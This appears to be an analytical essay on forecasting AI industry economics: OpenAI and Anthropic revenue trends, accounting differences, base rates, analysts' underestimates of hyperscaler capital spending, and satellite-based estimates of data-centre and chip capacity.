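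In *An update on AI's most important number*, written for Epoch AI, You and Bye (2026) added up the revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and about $105 billion by August 2026. Growth sped up as the companies got bigger, whereas it usually slows. You and Bye thought this might be temporary. Coding agents had become good enough to sell widely around the end of 2025, and the surge could fade as the one after ChatGPT's launch did, when OpenAI's growth dropped from more than tenfold in 2023 to threefold in 2024. It could also continue if each new level of ability brings in a new group of customers.

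A simple trend line matched OpenAI's reported run rate very closely for about a year. Epoch AI had calculated that the run rate grew by a factor of 3.2 a year between the end of 2023 and August 2025, when it was $13 billion. The table extends that trend and compares it with later reports.

| Date | Trend of 3.2 times a year | Reported run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $21 billion | about $21 billion |
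| August 2026 | $42 billion | over $40 billion |
| End of September 2026 | $50 billion | about $50 billion |
| End of November 2026 | $61 billion | about $50 billion |

(The first reported figure is You and Bye's combined $30 billion minus Anthropic's $9 billion.) A no-change forecast made in August 2025 would have been too low by a factor of almost four by September 2026. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the run rate at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier, and roughly 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast. That implies a target of about $62 billion, very close to the trend line. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the growth rate, 3.0 to 3.4 times a year, would have put the figure between $56 billion and $66 billion, so the result fell below the range.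 The range reflected how well the trend fitted past data, but not the possibility that the trend would break.

The reports attribute the flat revenue to the poor reception of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model and stronger competition. OpenAI replied that it is "rapidly growing" and that its enterprise run rate doubled in the third quarter. Two flat months are too few to establish a new trend, especially after a quarter in which annualised revenue grew by 50% (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

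There are better figures for Anthropic, because it filed accounts before listing its shares in November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier. The accounts also show that at least one leaked figure was about right. Fortune (2026) had reported that Anthropic's run rate passed $47 billion in May, and its second-quarter revenue works out at $46 billion a year. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

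### Two ways of counting the same sale

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are hard to compare because the companies count sales through cloud providers differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider that keeps $20. Anthropic counts $100 as revenue and the $20 as an expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI counts only the $80 it receives. The profit is the same either way, and Mills (2026) notes in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that both methods comply with American accounting rules.

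The choice of accounting method has a large effect on OpenAI's figure. In September 2026 news outlets reported a run rate of $70 billion for OpenAI. Mills explains that this figure came from restating OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method for investors, and that it was $50 billion by OpenAI's own method. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a source who says that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's figure by only about 6% to 10%. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion a year by its own method and $61 billion to $64 billion by OpenAI's. So Anthropic is clearly ahead if both companies use OpenAI's method, and the two are about level if both use Anthropic's.

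You and Bye's total of $105 billion for August also depends on the accounting method. It would be about $100 billion if both companies used OpenAI's method. If both used Anthropic's, it would be about $120 billion, assuming that OpenAI's September adjustment also held in August. A bet on the 2029 projection needs an agreed accounting method, because OpenAI could raise its reported revenue by 40% without extra sales by switching methods.

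### How much evidence it takes to overcome a tiny prior

Bayes' theorem is easiest to use with odds. A probability of one in 6,299 is the same as odds of 1 to 6,298. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if OpenAI will meet its projection than if it won't. Starting from the 3/*N* figure, it takes a likelihood ratio of 6,298 to reach even odds, and from the 1/(*N* + 2) figure it takes 18,898.

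An example with invented numbers shows how much OpenAI's 250% growth in 2025 might raise the probability of a 39-fold increase in revenue. If one in four companies on their way to such an increase had a first year that good, and only one in 4,000 of the rest did, the likelihood ratio would be 0.25 / 0.00025, or 1,000. Evidence that strong, which is extremely strong by most standards, would raise the probability from one in 6,299 to about 14%, and from one in 18,899 to about 5%.

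The invented numbers are hard to replace with real ones. To estimate the one in 4,000, a forecaster would have to count companies with a few billion dollars in sales that grew by 250% in a year and then faded. There may be hardly any, in which case this estimate would also have the problem of the zero count. The growth of 2026 is further evidence for the projection and the flat autumn is evidence against it, but neither is independent of the growth in 2025. One popular product could explain both years of fast growth, so multiplying the likelihood ratios for the two years as if they were independent would overstate the evidence for the projection.

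The starting probability also depends on which companies count as similar to OpenAI. The table applies 1/(*N* + 2) to five classes of companies, none of which includes a success. The first two class sizes come from Mauboussin and Callahan. The next two are invented for illustration, and the last is zero because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has had five years since its sales reached $2 billion.

| Reference class | Cases | Starting probability | Likelihood ratio needed for even odds |
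|---|---|---|---|
| All five-year periods for listed companies with sales of $2–5 billion | 18,897 | 0.005% | 18,898 |
| The same companies, counted once each | 2,229 | 0.045% | 2,230 |
| Software companies, if they are a tenth of those | 223 | 0.44% | 224 |
| Leading companies in earlier general-purpose technologies | 20 | 4.5% | 21 |
| Companies that mainly sell AI models | 0 | 50% | 1 |

A forecaster needs overwhelming evidence before taking OpenAI's revenue projection seriously if they start by comparing it with the growth of all listed companies, but none if they start with AI companies alone.

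### Which companies are similar to OpenAI?

The class of all companies has plenty of cases, but it includes steelmakers and supermarkets, and a steelmaker's growth arguably reveals little about OpenAI's. However, the class also includes the fast growers, and none of them reached 108% a year, so removing the steelmakers helps OpenAI's forecast less than one might expect.

**Software companies.** For the same reason, a narrower class taken from the same sample can't contain a success. The probability for software in the table is ten times higher only because there are fewer companies to count as evidence against success. You and Bye say that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year. OpenAI also has much higher costs than a typical software company. Mauboussin and Callahan cited an expected cash outflow of $17 billion for 2026, and Forlini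 reports that OpenAI now expects $45 billion. Growth that needs this much outside money can end when investors lose patience, even if customers still want the product.

Railways, electricity and the internet are general-purpose technologies that changed whole economies, and many people expect AI to do the same. There are only a few such technologies, and a technology can succeed while the companies building it do badly, as when the telecoms boom of the late 1990s ended in overcapacity and bankruptcies. Mauboussin and Callahan's sample already includes the American listed companies that led in computers, the internet and mobile phones, as long as they passed through the right size range.

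**AI companies alone.** Other AI companies resemble OpenAI most closely, but none has a complete five-year record, so the 50% in the table reflects only our lack of data. They also compete with each other. Anthropic's success shows that the AI market is growing quickly, but some of that success came at OpenAI's expense.

ByteDance, the private Chinese company that owns TikTok, comes close to a success outside the American listed companies. FutureSearch lists its revenue as growing from $1 billion in 2017 to $100 billion in 2023, or about 115% a year for six years, though from a smaller start than OpenAI's. FutureSearch chose its list from famous winners, so the list gives no base rate. But the ByteDance case shows that a count of zero among American listed companies doesn't establish a count of zero worldwide.

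Anthropic may become another example. Its annualized third-quarter revenue rose from $5.5 billion in 2025 to $68 billion in 2026. To match a 39-fold increase over five years, it would need to grow by about 34% a year for the next four. That is far above average for a company of its size, but slower than Tesla and Meta grew from $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue.

Base rates were still useful in 2025 as a rough guide to whether OpenAI's projection was likely. They mostly can't give a precise probability, because every class is either too broad to be relevant or too small to give a reliable number. But the first three classes in the table all put the starting probability below 0.5%, and the fourth, whose size is invented, puts it below 5%. The exception is a class with no completed cases. A forecaster needed strong evidence specific to OpenAI to treat the projection as likely, and some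 of that evidence arrived over the following year.

Switching to a narrow class also risks counting the same fact twice. If someone puts OpenAI in a narrower class because it is growing so fast, they have already used its growth to raise the starting probability, and they can't use it again as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Growth of 250% in a year is fairly ordinary among AI companies, so it is weak evidence within that class.

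A forecaster can now avoid much of the difficulty by asking how much growth is still needed. To get from a run rate of $50 billion at the end of November 2026 to revenue of $145 billion in 2029, OpenAI would need to grow by about 50% a year for a little over two and a half years. The later projection of $280 billion in 2030 would require about 60% a year for three and a half years. About 0.1% of companies that started with $2 billion to $5 billion in sales grew by 55% to 60% a year for five years, about twice as long as OpenAI needs for the 2029 figure. But OpenAI is much bigger than they were, and growth rates vary less among big companies. The standard deviation was 10.6 points for companies with $2 billion to $5 billion in sales and 9.6 points for those with $8 billion to $12 billion. It would be useful next to count the companies with sales of around $50 billion that grew by half each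 year for two or three years. There may be very few, but even a handful would give a better starting probability than a rule for zero cases.

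## Wall Street's estimates of spending on AI data centres

Most of the evidence on OpenAI's revenue comes from leaks, but the companies that build the data centres report their capital expenditure every quarter. Sell-side analysts publish forecasts of this spending, so anyone can compare the forecasts with the reported figures. The usual total covers Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Analysts call these five companies hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres.

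Their capex is only a rough measure of AI spending because it includes some things unrelated to AI and leaves out private companies and companies outside the United States. According to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), the total for 2026 overstates American AI investment by about $200 billion and understates the world's by about as much. This matters little for testing the analysts, who were forecasting the same total.

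### Three years of low estimates

Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied that spending would grow roughly 20% that year, but it grew more than 50% both times. The table adds 2026 and uses yearly spending figures from the asset manager Vanguard.

| Year | Consensus at start of year | Implied growth | Spending | Growth |
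|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $185 billion | about 20% | $241 billion | 56% |
| 2025 | about $290 billion | about 20% | $416 billion | 73% |
| 2026 | about $540 billion | 30% | $777 billion (expected) | 87% |

The dollar estimates for 2024 and 2025 are the previous year's spending plus 20%. The 2026 estimate comes from Finviz's *AI Overdrive*, which gives a consensus of $667 billion early in the year, after a $127 billion rise during one round of quarterly results.

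The outcome for 2026 still includes an estimate for the fourth quarter, but probably a reasonable one. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the company reports for every hyperscaler except Oracle. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. The four spent over $515 billion in the first nine months and plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year, which would require a fourth quarter about as large as the third or slightly larger.

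Earlier estimates were worse. Nguyen and Bary's *A $400 billion bonanza?* reported that in August 2025 analysts expected the same four companies to spend $402 billion in 2026. That is about 45% below $730 billion, the middle of the companies' current range. A small part of the gap may arise because Microsoft's own figure includes finance leases (long rentals that work much like purchases), which some analysts leave out.

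The next table follows the five-company consensus for 2026 and 2027 as analysts revised it.

| Date of estimate | For 2026 | For 2027 | Implied growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $465 billion | – | – |
| December 2025 | $527 billion | – | – |
| January 2026 | $540 billion | $600 billion | 11% |
| February 2026 | $667 billion | – | – |
| June 2026 | $750 billion | $920 billion | 22% |
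| August 2026 | $794 billion | over $1 trillion | over 26% |
| September 2026 | $790 billion | $1.1 trillion | 39% |

A few of these figures require subtraction or division. The Chinese financial journalist 赵 reports in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？* that the consensus for 2026 and 2027 combined rose from $1.14 trillion in January to $1.89 trillion in September. Subtracting $540 billion for 2026 from the January total leaves $600 billion for 2027. The June figures come from 龙's *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*, and the September figure for 2027 comes from 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026).

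Analysts nearly doubled their forecast for 2027 in eight months, before the year had started. The Barron's article *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* compared the August estimates for fiscal 2027 with analysts' first estimates for that year. The estimates had risen by an average of 183% across the five companies, against an average revision of 33% over the past decade. Alphabet's rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. Microsoft's had the smallest revision, at 78%.

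### Nvidia's sales

Much of this money goes to Nvidia, so a forecast of hyperscaler spending is partly a forecast of Nvidia's revenue. The Stack's *Jensen Huang* reports that Nvidia's data-centre sales were $51.2 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, an annual rate of about $205 billion. Goldman Sachs Global Institute's *Tracking Trillions* forecasts world spending on AI computing from the bank's March 2026 projections for Nvidia, assuming that Nvidia receives 75% of that spending.

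| Year | World spending on AI computing | Nvidia's 75% | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $494 billion | $371 billion | – |
| 2027 | $661 billion | $496 billion | 34% |
| 2028 | $808 billion | $606 billion | 22% |
| 2029 | $934 billion | $701 billion | 16% |
| 2030 | $1,073 billion | $805 billion | 15% |
| 2031 | $1,127 billion | $845 billion | 5% |

This is one bank's projection rather than a consensus, and most of it concerns the future, so it can't be added to the record of misses. It does show how analysts typically model a boom. Growth follows the current surge in the near years, then falls every year to 5%, the rate Goldman assumes for any year beyond its detailed projections.

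### Why the estimates were too low

In August 2025 analysts expected Alphabet to spend $9 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. That October the company raised its 2025 plan from $85 billion to between $91 billion and $93 billion, and promised "a significant increase" for 2026 without giving a number, as Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) records. Its first plan for 2026 was between $175 billion and $185 billion, which it raised in two steps to between $195 billion and $205 billion. That plan implies an increase of about $108 billion over 2025, twelve times what analysts had expected.

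The forecasts were too low for two reasons. Analysts badly underestimated the company's first spending plan, and the company then spent more than it had planned. For the five companies together, the two reasons mattered about equally. The consensus forecast for their 2026 spending rose by $127 billion when the first plans came out early in the year, and by another $127 billion between February and August.

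Companies publish guidance, their own forecasts of what they will spend. FactSet (2026) found that analysts' estimates for 2026 were close to this guidance and had risen with it, so they were bound to be wrong when the companies changed their plans. The analysts may have been anchoring, which means adjusting too little from a number they had been given. But staying close to guidance is also sensible, since a company knows more about its building plans than outsiders do. It is therefore hard to say whether the analysts were making a mistake at the time, though one who had added a margin for further increases would have done better in 2026.

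Microsoft and Meta attributed part of the increase in their planned spending to higher prices for components, including memory, according to the Miami Herald. An analyst could therefore have predicted the number of servers correctly and still have underestimated spending.

The first half of the miss comes from analysts' own assumptions about growth, made before companies had issued guidance for them to copy. In the third quarter of 2025, hyperscaler capex grew by 75% over the year before. Goldman Sachs reported in December 2025 that analysts expected growth to slow to 49% in the fourth quarter and to 25% by the end of 2026. FactSet noted that analysts kept pushing back the year in which they expected growth to peak.

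Fading growth toward a long-run average is normally good practice, because most fast growth fades, but it can make forecasts much too low when growth stays fast. If a company spends $100 billion this year after growing by 60%, a model that halves the growth rate each year forecasts $130 billion next year and about $150 billion the year after. If growth instead stays at 60%, the true figures are $160 billion and $256 billion. The first forecast is then 19% too low and the second 42% too low, although the only error is the assumption about when the slowdown starts.

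Analysts may have expected a slowdown because capex was so high relative to revenue. Chalfin and Pugh (2025), in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates*, written for the research firm CreditSights, described capex of 45% to 57% of revenue as historically unthinkable. Anyone who thinks that ratio has to fall will forecast capex growing more slowly than sales. This is a guess about the analysts' reasoning, because the published numbers show growth slowing but don't include the reasons for it.

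Several forecasters published estimates above the consensus for 2026, but they were still too low, with none reaching $777 billion. The weakest explanation for the low consensus is therefore that analysts privately expected more but were afraid to stand apart. In November 2025 Chalfin and Pugh forecast $602 billion. Goldman's company analysts expected $552 billion, according to a note copied in Reportify's *Americas Data Centers* (2025), and in December its strategists saw room for up to $200 billion above the consensus, or $727 billion. After the companies published their plans, Chalfin and Pugh (2026) raised their forecast to about $750 billion in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026*.

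One report suggests that published estimates run below what people believe. 赵 reports that Goldman described its 2027 forecast, which was above the consensus, as closer to what buy-side investors actually expected. But a bank's description of its own forecast isn't strong evidence, and the gap may exist only because some published estimates are out of date.

### Correcting the bias

If analysts have been too low three years in a row, the obvious response is to raise their next forecast. The simplest rule multiplies the growth they predict by the past ratio of actual to predicted growth. For 2024 the ratio was 56/20, or 2.8. For 2025 it was 3.6 and for 2026 it was 2.9, so the average is 3.1. The September consensus of $1.1 trillion for 2027 is 42% above Vanguard's figure for 2026. Applying the rule gives

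42% × 3.1 = 130% growth, or about $1.8 trillion.

Other corrections look just as reasonable. Actual spending in dollars was 1.30, 1.44 and 1.44 times the consensus. Multiplying $1.1 trillion by the average of 1.39 gives $1.5 trillion. Adding the average miss of 49 percentage points to the predicted growth gives the same result. The choice of correction changes the forecast by almost $300 billion, and three data points are too few to show which is best.

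The date of the consensus matters even more. In June analysts predicted 22% growth for 2027, and the first rule would have given a corrected forecast of about $1.3 trillion. By September the same rule gave $1.8 trillion, because analysts had raised their own forecast by about $180 billion and the correction magnified the increase.

It is also hard to see where $1.8 trillion would come from. Goldman calculated in May that repeating 2026's growth would take spending to about $1.4 trillion in 2027, while it expected the companies' operations to bring in $980 billion of cash. Goldman's most optimistic scenario in June, which included investment-grade borrowing as well as the companies' own cash, reportedly also stopped at $1.4 trillion. These limits are estimates, and companies may find other lenders, but the correction does not account for any such limit.

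A more basic problem is that three misses in one boom are not three independent tests. The same companies were responding to the same demand for AI, and the same analysts used much the same models. If *n* observations have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, they contain about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Take a correlation of 0.8, purely as an illustration. Three years then count as 1.2 independent observations. Splitting the data by company seems to give 15 observations, but at the same correlation they also count as only 1.2.

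Laplace's rule, which gave a starting probability for OpenAI's growth, can also be applied to the direction of the next miss. The probability that the next forecast will also be low is 4/5 if the three forecasts so far, all of them low, count as separate cases, but 2/3 if the whole boom counts as one case. Starting the record a year earlier would probably weaken the pattern further. Hyperscaler spending fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, so any forecast of growth for 2023 was too high.

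Analysts can also see that their past forecasts were too low. At the start of each year they predicted growth of 20%, 20% and then 30%, and for 2027 they already predict about 40%. If they raised their forecasts partly to correct this bias, a forecaster who scales up the new forecast by the old ratio is correcting the same bias twice.

Some correction still seems justified, because the estimates have been far too low and the companies have again promised to spend more without giving numbers. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Giving the past misses half weight, for example, would raise the September consensus by about 20%, to $1.3 trillion. The choice of half is arbitrary, but the result is close to the forecasts of people who have looked at the details. Goldman's strategists expected $1.2 trillion in September. The research firm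 TrendForce has raised its growth forecast from 50% to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Growth of 60% would bring the five companies' spending to about $1.24 trillion.

TrendForce's own total is over $1.5 trillion because it counts nine companies, four of them Chinese. Morgan Stanley's is about $1.6 trillion for eight companies, according to Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion*. Neither figure helps much in judging whether the five-company consensus is too low. Banks also earn fees from helping these companies raise money, so they are interested parties when they say how much the companies should spend.

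### What happens when spending turns

Analysts failed to predict three years of acceleration, and they again expect spending to level off. Vanguard puts the consensus at about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and $1.2 trillion for 2028, with little change in 2029 and 2030. The figures for the later years may rest on only a few estimates, and they could be too low if analysts are again expecting spending to level off too early. But at some point a forecast of levelling off will be about right, and after that such forecasts may be too high.

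S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) describes four phases in a capital spending cycle. Companies build because new investment earns good returns, keep building even as borrowing becomes more expensive, overshoot when new investment no longer earns more than its financing costs, and then cut back. S&P Global thinks the main danger is that companies switch from cash to debt before the spending has proved profitable. That switch has begun, and S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that the six largest hyperscalers, including SpaceX, will spend more cash than their operations bring in during both 2026 and 2027.

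Analysts who wait for company guidance before raising their estimates will probably also wait for it before cutting them, so their estimates will be too high when spending falls. Suppose spending reaches $1.1 trillion in 2027 and falls by 20% in 2028, to $880 billion. The current consensus for 2028 would be 36% too high. Someone who had learned from the boom to multiply the consensus by 1.39 would predict almost $1.7 trillion, nearly twice the true figure.

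Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, slightly less than analysts predicted, as Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. It has lowered its planned spending for the calendar year from roughly $190 billion in May to $170 billion. The company blamed the latest cut on suppliers delivering data-centre capacity late and said that demand still exceeded supply, so this looks like a delay rather than the start of a decline in spending.

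To spot a real downturn in AI spending, Goldman Sachs's economists watch early indicators, including imports of chipmaking equipment into Taiwan and South Korea, memory prices and the rental price of AI chips. Goldman reported that all of them were near the top of their range since 2022 in August 2026, which suggested that spending would keep growing in the near term. That period includes a small dip in 2023 but no bust, so nobody knows how much warning the indicators would give before one.

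## Counting chips, power and buildings to forecast computing capacity

The amount of computing capacity that a given capital expenditure buys depends on chip prices, power supplies and construction speed. Some forecasters therefore count the hardware directly, much as commodity analysts count mines and oil tanks.

A copper analyst starts by listing every open or planned mine, along with the tonnage and opening date its owner has announced. Analysts usually deduct about 5% from the tonnage of working mines to allow for strikes, floods and breakdowns. They count a smaller share of the tonnage from a mine under construction, and much less from one that still needs permits or money. The analyst then finds the stage of production that limits output. If the mines can supply enough ore for 25 million tons of metal but the smelters can process only enough for 23 million, the forecast is 23 million.

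Satellite images give a check that doesn't depend on what owners announce. Many crude oil tanks have a roof that floats on the oil, so it sinks as the tank empties and the tank wall casts a shadow on it. The outside of the wall also casts a shadow on the ground, and the two lengths show how full the tank is:

share full = 1 − (shadow on the roof / shadow on the ground).

If the shadows are 6 and 20 metres long, the tank is 70% full. This doesn't work for tanks with fixed roofs or for underground storage.

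### Data centres from above

Epoch AI tracks AI data centres in a similar way. Its researchers find sites through news reports, company statements and local permits, then buy satellite images of them, according to the *Methodology* for its data-centre database. In the images, they look for a substation, rows of backup generators and large cooling units outside the buildings. Diesel generators pollute, so owners usually need an air-quality permit, which lists the number and size of the generators.

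The cooling units matter most, because nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so that it can estimate a unit's capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans. Then

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead,

where IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit for the building implied.

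Results are usually less exact. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of it. But the researchers had tuned the model on those same figures, so it should do somewhat worse on new sites. They think 80% of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, or between about 71 and 140 MW for an estimate of 100 MW.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which is impossible for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

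The database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so adding up the sites doesn't give a world total. Trackers also disagree about individual sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that Epoch AI found Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, would be the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. The reason is hard to find out because SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model privately, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

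### Huawei's site at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate for one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, ruled out one of the campus's three zones because its buildings had too little cooling for AI chips. That left four buildings with cooling for 286 MW of IT power, and three of them were running. In the satellite images the fans had coloured "ghosts", a sign that they were turning, and one building appeared to have water vapour above a cooling tower.

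Only about 76% of the equipment racks in the area are reportedly in use, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses that figure to estimate 170 MW for the three running buildings. To work out which chips were inside, Cottier and Bye looked at what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.

Forecasters compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, multiples of the computing power of an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A 910C is about 0.76 H100-equivalents, so the site has about 81,000, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even at the upper end of the interval, the site would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

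The type of chip can be harder to establish than the power. *AI data centers updates* records that Epoch AI raised its estimate for another Huawei site, in Wuhu, to 97,000 H100-equivalents on 1 November. Five days later, Epoch AI cut it to 53,000 after changing its view of which chips the site held. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW.

### The tightest link in chip production

An AI chip needs a processor, usually made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A process called advanced packaging joins them. The scarcest of the three limits how many chips can be made.

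The table shows how many of Nvidia's B300 chips the world could have made in 2025 if all the supply had gone into them. The supply figures come from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components and a related Epoch AI analysis. The yields of 20 and 15 chips per wafer are illustrative assumptions.

| Input | Supply in 2025 | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 2.4 million | 48 million chips, at 20 per wafer |
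| Packaging wafers | 600,000 | 9 million chips, at 15 per wafer |
| Memory | $35 billion | 8 million chips, at 288 gigabytes each and $15 per gigabyte |

Memory is the limiting component here, but only narrowly. At $10 per gigabyte, there would be enough memory for 12 million chips, and packaging would be the limit instead. Epoch AI's *AI chip components* accounts for this kind of uncertainty by running its calculation 10,000 times with different plausible inputs. Epoch AI has more confidence in the yearly totals than in those for single quarters.

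The main constraint on AI chip production also changes over time. Around the start of 2025, the four largest American designers of AI chips used 98% to 99% of the world's advanced packaging. Their share fell to about 85% after TSMC expanded, while memory became extremely scarce in the second half of the year. The four companies used only about 10% of advanced processor wafers in 2025, so a forecaster who counted wafers alone would have thought that chip production could grow several times over.

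The same mistake would be even worse for Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that Huawei could get millions of processors from less than half of the advanced wafers its supplier SMIC can make. But Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028.

Nvidia has given outsiders one good chance to check their chip counts. Its chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales, which divides Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices, gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Since a Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, the combined estimate is roughly 7% too low in computing power. That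 is close, but the check is not fully independent because Epoch AI had adjusted its Hopper prices partly to fit the same announcement.

Forecasts of future supply have done worse. In January 2025 the analyst firm Creative Strategies expected TSMC to have packaging capacity of more than 80,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. The firm admits in *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* that this was 2.7 to 3.2 times its 2023 forecast for 2025, which implies an earlier figure of 25,000 to 30,000. Industry estimates put the real capacity at 65,000 to 75,000. In 2023 the firm also saw little chance that packaging would still be a bottleneck after 2024, yet in July 2026 TSMC still described it as tight enough to limit customers' growth. Supply had grown much faster than the firm expected, and demand had grown faster still. A bottleneck is a useful guide to the next few quarters, but over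 two years a supplier with eager customers can add enough capacity to remove it.

### A small supply balance

Suppose a group of data centres has 1,000 MW running, and its owners have announced another 4,000 MW for the coming year. The sites and shares in this table are invented.

| Stage | Announced MW | Share expected by year-end | Expected MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
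| Roof on and cooling installed | 800 | 90% | 720 |
| Shell under construction | 1,200 | 60% | 720 |
| Land not yet cleared | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| **Total** | 5,000 | | 2,640 |

A real site supplies the other numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's data centre in Aiken has 58,300 B300 chips in 129 MW, and a computing capacity of 147,000 H100-equivalents. That works out at 452 chips per megawatt and about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip. The forecast is then

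2,640 MW × 452 × 2.5 = 3.0 million H100-equivalents.

Taking the announcements at face value would give a forecast of 5.7 million. The new buildings also need about 740,000 chips. If the supplier can deliver only 600,000, chips are the tightest constraint and the forecast drops to 2.6 million.

Forecasts of computing capacity depend heavily on which chips they assume. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 1,140 at Aiken. In October 2026 Epoch AI cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents after replacing some of Nvidia's new Rubin chips in its model with B300s. Over longer periods, a forecast that holds computing capacity per megawatt constant will be too low. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the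 record for power has doubled every ten months. The difference implies that computing capacity per megawatt at the largest sites has grown by about 40% a year.

### How late do large projects run?

The shares expected by year-end are the least reliable numbers in the balance, and a base rate could replace some of the guesswork. Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford has collected records of more than 16,000 large projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% of them met both their budget and their schedule.

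Applying 8.5% to the announced 4,000 MW would leave 340 MW of new capacity instead of 1,640. That is far too harsh, because a project that opens on time but over budget fails Flyvbjerg's test, and a building due in June that opens in August still counts at the end of the year. The length of the delay is more useful. The record for power at a single site has been growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. If total capacity is due to grow that fast, a three-month delay to every project would leave capacity at any date 19% below plan (2.3^0.25 is about 1.23), and a six-month delay would leave it 34% below.

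Data centre builders can reply that most of Flyvbjerg's projects were one-offs, while a data centre consists of similar halls filled with standard equipment. Workers get faster with practice, and the owner can switch on one hall while others are unfinished. Flyvbjerg makes the same argument for modular projects in general. In his data, solar farms went over budget by an average of 1% and nuclear plants by 120%. (Those are costs, but late projects tend to be expensive ones.)

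The time it takes to bring a data centre into operation varies, even between nearly identical buildings. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that many of the large sites Epoch AI tracks are due to reach full capacity within two years, but that the time from construction to operation ranges from just over one year to about 3.6. At Horinger, two nearly identical buildings were structurally complete in February 2025, except that one lacked a few cooling towers. The building with all its towers was running by June, but Epoch AI did not find the other running until May 2026. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. A standard design can't make up for missing cooling, power or chips, and the power supply may need a new substation or gas plant, which is itself a one-off project.

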